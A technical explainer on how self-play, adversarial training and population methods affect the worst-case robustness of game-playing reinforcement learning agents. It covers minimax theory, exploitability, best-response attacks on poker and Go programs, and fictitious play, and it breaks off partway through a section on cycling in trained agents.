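# Self-play, adversarial training and ensembles as routes to robustness in multi-agent reinforcement learning

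## Games, policies and equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Its best-known successes are in games such as Go and poker, where programs that learned largely by playing against themselves have beaten top human professionals. But a trained agent will eventually face opponents it never met in training, and some of them may look for its weaknesses. Researchers call an agent robust if it performs well even against the opponent that is hardest for it. Self-play, adversarial training and ensembles are three ways to train robust agents, and they differ mainly in which opponents the agent faces during training.

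Most of the theory behind self-play, adversarial training and ensembles dates from between 1928 and 1953, before the programs that use them. Its firmest results concern two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. For those games, it describes precisely what a perfectly robust agent would do.

### From one learner to two players

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. The standard model for a single learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only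 on the present state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This model has no place for a second learner, because it treats everything outside the agent as machinery that never changes its behaviour. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley supplied the wider model in 1953, as Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, recount, and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, applied it to learning agents in 1994. A two-player Markov game is a tuple

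$$(S, A_1, A_2, T, R_1, R_2, \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of states, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the sets of actions available to each player. Both players act at every step. The transition function $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state given the current state and both actions, and the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ determine each player's reward separately. Turn-based games such as Go also fit the model, because only one player has a choice to make in each state.

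The game is zero-sum if $R_1 = -R_2$, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. A single number, $V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}$, then describes the average outcome of a match between policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. It is player 1's expected discounted reward from the starting state, which player 1 tries to maximize and player 2 tries to minimize. Littman concedes that assuming a zero-sum game rules out cooperation.

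### Rock-paper-scissors

The smallest useful example has one state and one move. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Game theorists say "strategy" where reinforcement learning researchers say "policy". A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, such as rock in rock-paper-scissors. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A best response is a policy that scores highest against a given opponent whose policy is fixed. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which wins every round.

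In many games, no policy is best against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper loses every round to always playing scissors. Littman describes the game-theoretic solution, which is to judge each policy by its result against the opponent it does worst against, then choose the policy whose worst result is highest.

For rock-paper-scissors the calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose player 1 plays the three actions with probabilities $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$, and wants to be sure of an average score of at least $v$ whatever the opponent does. That requires

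$$p_P - p_S \ge v, \qquad p_S - p_R \ge v, \qquad p_R - p_P \ge v,$$

where the three conditions cover an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors respectively. The left-hand sides add up to zero, so $3v \le 0$ and no policy can guarantee more than 0. A guarantee of exactly 0 needs $p_P \ge p_S \ge p_R \ge p_P$, which forces all three probabilities to equal 1/3. In larger games the same reasoning becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer solves.

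The number that comes out is the minimax value of the game. There are two ways to arrive at it. If player 1 reveals its policy first and player 2 picks the most damaging reply, the best that player 1 can secure is

$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}.$$

If player 2 has to go first instead, the lowest score to which it can hold player 1 is

$$v_2 = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}.$$

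Replying can never be worse than revealing, so $v_1$ is at most $v_2$. The minimax theorem states that the two are equal. John von Neumann proved it in 1928 for games like the one in the table, and *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) states it for zero-sum Markov games. This shared number is the value $v$ of the game, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes solving a Markov game as finding policies that attain it. The theorem depends on players being able to use mixed strategies. If both players had to use pure strategies in rock-paper-scissors, whoever revealed first would lose, so $v_1$ would be −1 and $v_2$ would be +1.

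A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their strategies. He also noted that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, but that this need not hold in other games. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third.

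### Why an equilibrium policy cannot lose, and where the guarantee stops

Take an equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ of a two-player zero-sum game. Since $\pi_2^*$ is a best response to $\pi_1^*$, player 2 cannot do better with any other policy. In a zero-sum game, doing better for player 2 means exactly pushing $V$ down. So for every possible opponent $\pi_2$,

$$V^{\pi_1^*,\pi_2} \ge V^{\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*} = v.$$

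If the rules treat both seats alike, swapping the players turns $v$ into $-v$ but leaves the game unchanged, so $v$ must be 0 and player 1 at least breaks even on average. If the rules favour one side, the players can alternate seats to cancel the advantage. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state the guarantee with the same condition in their paper on Pluribus, a program for six-player poker.

The guarantee covers the average over many games, so an equilibrium player can still lose any single game. It also does not ensure a large gain against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the one-third mixture only ties on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every round. Brown and Sandholm point out that an equilibrium policy does better in more complex games, because opponents there make real mistakes and the policy gains from them. A player who departs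 from equilibrium to exploit a weakness more heavily generally becomes exploitable in turn.

With three or more players, the proof fails at the step that requires one player's gain to be the other's loss. In equilibrium, no player profits from deviating alone, but a player who follows an equilibrium policy can still be hurt by other players' choices. Brown and Sandholm illustrate a related problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes a different one and takes its own place in it, the resulting positions are unlikely to be evenly spaced. This problem cannot arise in two-player zero-sum games, where policies from separately computed equilibria always form an equilibrium together. Pluribus still beat elite professionals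 at six-player poker, so the methods can work without the guarantee, but their success in games with more than two players has to be established empirically.

Shared interests cause the same difficulty with only two players. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both drivers keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A driver who keeps right avoids crashes only in countries where other drivers do the same. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, reproduced this in a simulated traffic game in which ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals. Some training runs settled on keeping left and others on keeping right. Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with, but worse with agents from a run that had settled on the other side.

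Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, restrict their attacks to zero-sum games because, they note, even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games like driving. A hostile driver who is willing to wreck their own car can usually wreck another, so beating an agent on the road need not reveal any fault in its driving. In a symmetric zero-sum game, however, an opponent can win on average only if the agent's policy departs from equilibrium. This is why most research on robustness to opponents uses such games.

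### Freezing one player

Suppose now that one player has finished training and its policy no longer changes. Call it the victim, with policy $\pi_v$, and call the player who trains against it the attacker. From the attacker's side the victim is now just another part of the environment, like friction or the weather. Gleave and colleagues write the attacker's transitions and rewards as

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_v, s'),$$

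where $s$ is the present state, $s'$ the next one, $a_\alpha$ the attacker's action, and $a_v$ an action drawn from the victim's policy $\pi_v$ in state $s$. The victim's choices have disappeared into the dynamics. What remains is a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker, and its optimal policy is a best response to the victim.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the reduction. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The attacker's average reward is then 0 for rock, +1/4 for paper and −1/4 for scissors. The attacker can learn to play paper without any game theory, by trying each action often enough and comparing the averages. If the victim instead played each action a third of the time, all three averages would be 0 and the attacker would gain nothing by favouring one action.

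Lanctot et al. (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that once the other players are fixed, any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response. The attacker's task is also easier than that of two agents learning at the same time, because each of those agents faces an environment that changes as the other improves. Nor does the attacker need to randomise, because fixing the other players leaves it with a Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, even when equilibrium play in the game requires randomising.

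In the set-up of Gleave and colleagues, the attacker can sample the victim's actions as often as it likes but has no access to the network's weights. Since it does not know $\pi_v$, it does not know $T_\alpha$ either, and has to learn from play. They assume that the victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker trains, and argue that this is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

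### Average case and worst case

A policy $\pi$ can be strong in two quite different senses. Its average-case performance is its expected score against opponents drawn from some distribution $D$, say the players on a public server:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2 \sim D}\left[V^{\pi,\pi_2}\right].$$

The worst-case performance of a policy $\pi$ is $\min_{\pi_2} V^{\pi,\pi_2}$, its score against a best response. The policy's exploitability is how far this score falls below the value of the game. A policy with a high average score against opponents drawn from a distribution $D$ can still have a low worst-case score if the most damaging opponents are rare in $D$ or missing from it.

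Littman's 1994 experiments used a toy version of soccer on a 4-by-5 grid. On each turn, two players simultaneously choose to move in one of four directions or stand still. A player carrying the ball loses it by walking into the other player, and scores by carrying it into the goal. When the defender blocks the attacker's path, the attacker has to randomise, because a clever defender can stop any fixed choice indefinitely.

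Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. He trained two with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that estimates how good each action is in each state and takes the best. He trained the other two with his own method, minimax-Q, which computes the mixture of actions that does best against the opponent's most damaging reply. For each method, one policy trained against a player who moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind. Littman then froze each policy and used Q-learning to train a challenger against it. The figures are the percentages of completed games that each policy won.

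| Policy | Against random play | Against a hand-written policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, practice against random play | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, practice against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, practice against random play | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, practice against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy in the bottom row has the best record in the first two columns but won none of its roughly 1,200 games against its challenger. Littman attributes this largely to Q-learning's search for deterministic policies, since every deterministic offence in this game has a perfect defence. He attributes the policy's 76.3% against the hand-written opponent to luck, because its defence happened to suit that opponent. The minimax-Q policies did far better against their challengers but fell short of the 50% that an equilibrium policy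 would reach, which he takes as a sign that they had not converged. He calls the better of them beatable "but only barely so", which understates the gap between its 37.5% and 50%. The results may overstate the robustness of all four policies, since each challenger was produced by a learning run and a stronger one might have won more.

Programs much stronger than a small table of values can have the same problem, even in games that don't require randomisation. In Go, players alternate moves and see the whole board, so an optimal deterministic policy exists and a lack of randomness can't excuse failure. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) examined whether gains in average-case strength lead to worst-case robustness, and found that even superhuman programs can fail catastrophically. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found the same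 after trying several defences, although they had chosen Go because it especially favours the defender.

Self-play trains the learner against current or earlier copies of itself. Adversarial training exposes it to opponents, disturbances or positions that the trainer selects because they defeat it. Ensemble methods either train it against a varied population of opponents or give it a set of policies from which it draws one to play.

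## Exploitability and what makes an opponent simpler

In symbols, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = v - \min_{\pi_2} V^{\pi,\pi_2}.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, and any other policy has a positive one. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, and only three replies need checking, so the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{expl} = \max\left(p_R - p_S,\; p_S - p_P,\; p_P - p_R\right).$$

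The three terms are the average winnings of opponents who always play paper, rock and scissors, respectively. The rock-heavy policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 loses most to paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. A policy that always plays rock has the maximum exploitability, 1.

Researchers also measure the exploitability of a pair of policies. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) defines it as NashConv divided by the number of players. NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other player's policy stays fixed. If both players use the rock-heavy policy, each could gain 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is again 0.25. Published figures can differ by a factor of two depending on whether they report NashConv or exploitability.

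### Exact values and lower bounds

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a true best response, which a program does by working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the responder's decisions, it averages the results of each action over what the victim might hold and do, then keeps the action with the highest average. In the worst case it has to visit the whole game tree. Researchers did this in 2011 for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit version has about $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$, which is too many for an exact computation.

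The usual substitute is to build an attacker $\alpha$ and measure how much it wins. For any attacker,

$$v - V^{\pi,\alpha} \le \mathrm{expl}(\pi),$$

because the minimum in the definition covers every possible opponent and $\alpha$ is one of them. Suppose an attacker trains against the rock-heavy policy and stops early, when it plays paper 60% of the time and rock and scissors 20% each. It wins $0.6 \times 0.25 - 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.10$ a round, less than half of what is available. An attacker that got stuck on rock would win nothing, although the victim would be exactly as exploitable as before. A successful attack thus proves that a weakness exists, up to the statistical error of a finite number of games, while a failed attack may only reflect a poor attacker.

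### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers ran into this problem early, because their programs were meant to approximate an equilibrium and nobody could check how close they came. The strongest no-limit programs of the 2010s solved a smaller version of the game that grouped similar hands together and allowed only a few bet sizes. They then translated real situations into that smaller game. The programs played one another at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ranked them but gave no absolute measure of their quality.

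*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents an attack method called local best response. It requires no training, but the attacker needs the victim's probability of taking each action with every hand it might hold. The attacker then plays ordinary hands of poker as follows.

1. At the start of a hand, the attacker gives equal probability to every pair of private cards the victim could hold. A full deck has 1,326 pairs, and the attacker rules out those that include its own cards.
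2. When the victim takes action $a$ in public situation $s$, the attacker multiplies the probability $r(h)$ of each hand $h$ by $\pi_v(a \mid s, h)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact because the attacker knows the victim's policy.
3. On its own turn, the attacker deals out every possible set of remaining public cards to find $w$, its chance of winning if nobody bets again. With $P$ chips in the pot and $c$ chips needed to call, calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$.
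4. For each bet size $b$ under consideration, it works out the probability $f$ that the victim folds and its own chance $w'$ of winning against the hands that would not fold. The bet is worth $fP + (1-f)\left[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\right]$.
5. It takes the action worth most, or folds if none is worth more than 0.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the attacker has nothing to call, and $w$ is 0.6. Checking is worth 60 chips. If the victim folds to a bet of 100 chips 40% of the time and $w'$ is 0.5, betting is worth $40 + 0.6 \times 50 = 70$ chips, so the attacker bets.

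The method looks only one action ahead and assumes that all betting then stops, which is usually false. But it always plays legal poker, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. The table gives some of these winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. The third program in the table kept every card distinct but considered only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all its chips.

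| Options open to the attacker | Slumbot | Act1 | All cards distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Two bet sizes, from the third betting round | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the first round | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes, from the third round | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

On this scale, the competition's top three programs had differed by less than 24 in their matches. Lisý and Bowling conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that every competition program they tested was exploitable for more than 3,180. A player who folds every hand loses 750, less than a quarter of what each program would have lost to its worst opponent.

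The right-hand column shows most clearly why a failed attack is poor evidence that a program is hard to exploit. Limited to the two bet sizes the program had prepared for, the attacker lost 536 a hand. An exact best response with the same limits would have won 90, so the attack missed a real but modest weakness. Given more bet sizes, the attacker won 2,403 from the same program. The two rows with 56 bet sizes also suggest that local best response is far from the best possible. A true best response can never gain from having fewer options, yet the attacker won about five times as much from Slumbot when it had to wait until the third round to bet, because without that restriction it bet heavily too early.

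Lisý and Bowling call Act1 the least exploitable program in their experiments, although it had lost to Slumbot in direct play. A program can beat another and still be more exploitable, but this ranking compares two lower bounds on exploitability and is not stable. When the attacker could use all 56 bet sizes from the first round, Slumbot looked much less exploitable than Act1.

### Approximate best response

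Local best response depends on a rule of thumb for valuing a poker hand, and Go has no obvious equivalent. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network that learns from play against the frozen victim. Their attacker also chooses its moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating them one at a time.

For each simulation, the attacker first samples what the victim might be holding, with probabilities from Bayes' rule as in the poker method. In Go nothing is hidden, so it starts from the board. It then moves down the search tree, picking moves on its own turns that look promising or that it has rarely tried, and taking moves from the victim's actual policy on the victim's turns. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win, and the search passes the estimate back up the tree. After many simulations, the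 attacker chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the network to predict these choices and the final result, which improves the next round of searches.

Timbers and colleagues tested the method on seven versions of the card game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard, all small enough to compute an exact best response. Against rough approximations of an equilibrium, it won 94.9% to 99.9% of what the exact best response would win. It did less well in no-limit poker, where it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That is less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response had won from the original, so a more general attacker that uses far more computation does not necessarily give a tighter bound.

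In Go, Timbers and colleagues trained attackers against two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned the game by self-play. The versions differed in how the network learned to evaluate positions. The first attackers won about 40% of games against the stronger version and about 20% against the weaker one, with each version using 800 simulations a move. The researchers then trained in stages, starting against a victim limited to one simulation a move and raising the limit to 800, and reported a win rate of around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* breaks this result down by search budget, giving 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits, the number of positions the program examines before a move. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players alternate colours, a 65% win rate corresponds to an exploitability of at least 0.3.

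The victims were the same in the first attacks and the staged ones, so anyone who had stopped at 20% would have wrongly concluded that the weaker version was fairly safe. AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits is less certain because this copy never played a human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* uses chains of results against other programs to estimate that it was somewhere between a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

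The method also indicates how hard a best response is to learn, whereas exploitability measures only the damage that response does. In Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with a policy from seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The two have almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the second was much harder for the learning attacker to exploit because it required a more complicated reply.

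### Trained best responses in Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki et al., 2025) used trained best responses to test Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each player holds a hidden string of digits, and players take turns bidding on how often some digit occurs across all the hands, with each bid higher than the last. When all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder collects one unit from each of them if the bid was correct and pays each of them one unit if it was not. Solly learned by self-play in a reduced version where each player holds three digits, each from 1 to 3.

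The team froze Solly at different stages of its training and trained small networks to beat each frozen copy. The networks learned through deep Q-learning, a neural-network form of the method Littman used for his challengers. In the three-player game, one network learned while two copies of Solly filled the other seats. Its average reward was about 1.0 a round against a copy from very early in training and about 0.25 against later ones. A player can earn at most 2 by making successful bids. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against its trained opponent and lost 12 units per 100 hands, with a standard error of 3.

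The two-player result is good evidence that Solly has a weakness, since chance alone would rarely produce a loss of four standard errors. Against elite human players, Solly won 48% of 100 hands and lost 4 units per 100 hands, but the standard error of 10 is too large for that result to show whether it has a weakness.

The falling reward in the three-player game is harder to interpret. Dewey and colleagues call their scores a lower bound. When they made the network's hidden layers four times as large, it did no better, so limited network capacity is a less likely explanation. But both networks used the same learning algorithm, which may have its own limits. As in Leduc poker, later versions of Solly may be harder to learn to exploit, so the falling reward may overstate how much less exploitable they are.

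A low score also means less with three players, where equilibrium play carries no guarantee. The test covers one opponent who deviates while the other two seats play as Solly does, but not two opponents whose play happens to fit together. In a preliminary trial against two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model, Solly lost 3 units per 100 rounds, while one of the copies gained 15. Dewey and colleagues suspect accidental collusion. Both copies bid predictably from their hands, so each could infer the other's hand from its bids.

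### Four ways for an opponent to be simpler

An opponent that beats a strong agent may be simpler than its victim in several ways. It may have taken less compute to train, be weaker against everyone else, be simple enough to write as a short script, or use a strategy that a person can carry out unaided. An opponent often has some of these properties but not others, as shown by the attacks on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

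*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two trained attackers. The first took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and beat KataGo only when KataGo used little or no search. The second took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14%, and beat KataGo at superhuman settings. Both attackers lose to amateurs, even though the second used more than a hundred times as much compute as the first.

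Scripts can require even less compute. One that researchers tried against KataGo places stones at random along the outermost free edge of the board, which anyone who knows the rules could do. It won 45% of its games as white when KataGo played without search, but stopped working once KataGo searched as few as four positions a move. Local best response is also a script that needs no training, but no person could carry it out, since it may query the victim's policy more than a thousand times for every bet it considers.

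A Go expert on the research team studied the games of the attacker that took more compute to train, then copied its strategy without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server. A person can therefore carry out this attack, but finding it took substantial compute, and the expert who used it is a strong player. None of the scripts the team tested reproduced the attack's success.

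The distinction matters for judging a threat because training an exploiter usually requires a copy of the victim and many thousands of games against it. An attacker needs neither once someone has found a strategy that people can learn.

### A cycle of wins

Low training compute cannot by itself show that an opponent is exploiting a weakness. A more efficient training method might produce a Go program that beats KataGo with a tenth of the compute simply by being better at Go. To rule this out, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* looks for a non-transitive triangle, in which the exploiter beats the victim, the victim beats a baseline player, and the baseline beats the exploiter. In that paper, the baseline is a human amateur who loses to KataGo but beats the exploiter.

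The reasoning is easiest to see with ratings. Systems such as Elo, used in chess and Go, give each player one number, and the higher-rated player should win more than half the games. A triangle would then require

$$R_{\text{exploiter}} > R_{\text{victim}} > R_{\text{baseline}} > R_{\text{exploiter}},$$

which is impossible. General strength of the kind a rating measures therefore cannot explain all three results, and the exploiter's win must depend on something particular to its victim.

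A triangle is evidence of a specific weakness, but a missing triangle doesn't rule one out, because the exploiter may also play well. The Go expert who beat the KataGo-based program was plainly using a specific weakness, but would also beat most amateurs, so an amateur baseline gives no triangle.

### Three measures of robustness

If every large game-playing agent is exploitable to some degree, a developer needs to know how easily an opponent can exploit it. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures. An agent has human robustness if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. It has high training-compute robustness if an attacker needs a lot of computation to train an opponent that defeats it. It has high inference-compute robustness if it can efficiently overcome its vulnerabilities by computing for longer during play. Tseng and colleagues describe this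 last measure as more speculative.

An agent can do well when measured by how often it loses to an attacker, but badly when measured by how much compute it took to train that attacker. One defended Go program lost 81% of its games at 512 visits to an attacker trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. With more search, at 4,096 visits, it lost only 4% to the same attacker.

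Estimates of training-compute robustness, like estimates of exploitability, depend on which attacks have been found. The known attack that took the least compute to train gives only an upper bound on the compute needed, since someone may later find an attack that takes less. Human robustness avoids the question of compute but depends on a judgement about which mistakes a person would make. That judgement is easier in Go, which has many expert players, than in a game that few people know.

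Robustness from inference compute is easy to overestimate, because extra search can also make the victim harder for the attacker to predict. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that, against a victim using eight visits, the less compute-intensive of the two KataGo attackers won 15% of its games when it planned as if the victim did not search, and 88% when it simulated the victim's search. Most of the apparent protection at eight visits therefore came from the attacker's faulty model of its opponent. Even when simulating the victim's search, however, the same attacker won only 8% of its games at 16 visits.

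## Three strategies as three choices of opponent

Self-play, adversarial training and population training can all use the same learning algorithm and training loop, and need to differ only in the choice of opponent. At stage $k$ the trainer has a set of policies and a probability distribution $\sigma_k$ over them, and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw an opponent from $\sigma_k$.
2. Play a game against it while its policy stays fixed.
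3. Adjust the learner towards a higher score, and return to step 1 until the learner stops improving or the budget runs out.
4. Update the set of opponents and compute the next distribution, $\sigma_{k+1}$.

If the learner improves as far as it can, its next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_2\sim\sigma_k}\left[V^{\pi,\pi_2}\right],$$

which is a best response to the mixture $\sigma_k$. The quantity in brackets is an average-case score, so none of these methods trains for the worst case directly. Any robustness has to come from the choice of $\sigma_k$.

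Lanctot and colleagues showed that several older methods differ only in this distribution, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) fits many newer ones into a similar loop. The table lists the main rules, where $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ are the learner's successive versions.

| Rule | Source of opponents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Latest-copy self-play | The learner | All on $\pi_k$ |
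| Fictitious play | The learner's whole history | $1/k$ on each version |
| Recent-window self-play | The learner's recent history | Equal within the window |
| Prioritised self-play | The learner's whole history | Higher for versions that the learner seldom beats |
| Newest exploiter only | A separate policy trained to beat $\pi_k$ | All on that policy |
| Fixed population | Policies chosen in advance | Fixed |
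| Growing population | Best responses found so far | A Nash equilibrium of the game restricted to them |

### Rock-paper-scissors under each rule

Suppose the learner starts with rock and always finds a full best response. Under latest-copy self-play, it switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle for as long as training continues. Each version beats the one before it in every round, so a developer who looked only at those matches would see constant progress, even though exploitability stays at its maximum of 1.

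Training against only the newest exploiter produces the same cycle. If the learner plays rock, the exploiter plays paper, so the learner switches to scissors. The next exploiter plays rock, so the learner switches to paper, and the one after that plays scissors, so the learner returns to rock. The moves of learner and exploiter, in order, are rock, paper, scissors, rock, paper, scissors. Self-play and adversarial training produce the same sequence here because a full best response to a copy of the learner is an exploiter of the learner. Self-play makes that exploiter the next learner, while adversarial training uses it as a practice opponent for the existing learner.

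Training against a fixed population ends the cycling but can leave the learner with a permanent weakness. Against a population of half rock and half paper, paper scores 1/2 on average, scissors 0 and rock −1/2, so the learner settles on paper, which always loses to scissors. Changing the weights does not help. If rock makes up less than a third of the population, the best response is scissors, which always loses to rock, even though rock is in the population. A learner that maximised its worst score against the two members would play paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third. It would win an average of 1/3 a round against either member but lose 2/3 a round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

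The trainer can find the missing opponent by growing the population of policies. In the double oracle method, which dates from 2003, the trainer repeatedly solves the game restricted to the policies found so far and adds a best response to that solution. Zhang and colleagues work through rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock. The best response to rock is paper, so paper is added. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three present, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time. No reply scores more than 0 against that mixture, so the search can stop.

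This procedure eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game if the best responses are exact, as Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) note in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*. Exploitability need not fall gradually along the way. Here, the population's equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 1 with one or two actions and 0 with three. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the method may have to list every strategy in the game, as it does here. Policy-space response oracles, their extension of the method to larger games, replace exact best responses with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

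### Fictitious play

In 1951, George Brown proposed a different remedy for cycling called fictitious play, in which each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. If both players start the same way and break ties the same way, each is in effect responding to the average of its own past play.

*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when ties go to rock first and then to paper. The learner plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. It still cycles through the three moves, but each run is two rounds longer than the last because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. The counts at the end of some scissors runs show how the average changes.

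| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |

At these points the exploitability after $t$ rounds is $2/(3\sqrt{t})$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes about 4,400.

In fictitious play, only the average of the learner's past policies improves. The learner's last 59 replies before round 900 are all scissors, so an opponent who met it then could win every time with rock. To benefit, an agent has to play the average, and the original neural-network versions kept a separate record of the agent's own behaviour for this purpose, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Many later systems only sample old checkpoints (saved copies of the learner) as opponents. If the developer then deploys the newest checkpoint, the convergence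 theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem is about the average.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play approaches equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but it can be very slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after $t$ rounds always shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Wang disproved this with a ten-action game in which the error shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first move. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy cancels progress in the others. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) extended the result to games with rates of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards. In the paper's 76-action game, $k$ is 8, so halving the error eventually takes 256 times as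 many rounds. Abernethy and colleagues built these games to be hard, and researchers don't yet know which properties of a game guarantee the faster rate.

The average may also keep moving among several equilibria, since Robinson's theorem only guarantees that it approaches the set of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which the average never settles on one point, however the players break ties. This doesn't harm robustness, because any of the equilibria is good enough. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play may not converge to an equilibrium at all. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes an example that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964, a variant of rock-paper-scissors.

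### Cycling in trained agents

Real learners take small steps and rarely reach a full best response, so they might avoid these cycles. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) tested this on rock-paper-scissors matches of ten rounds, in which players remembered the last three rounds. The researchers trained a neural network under each rule for 12,800 matches, saved 100 checkpoints, and played the checkpoints against one another.

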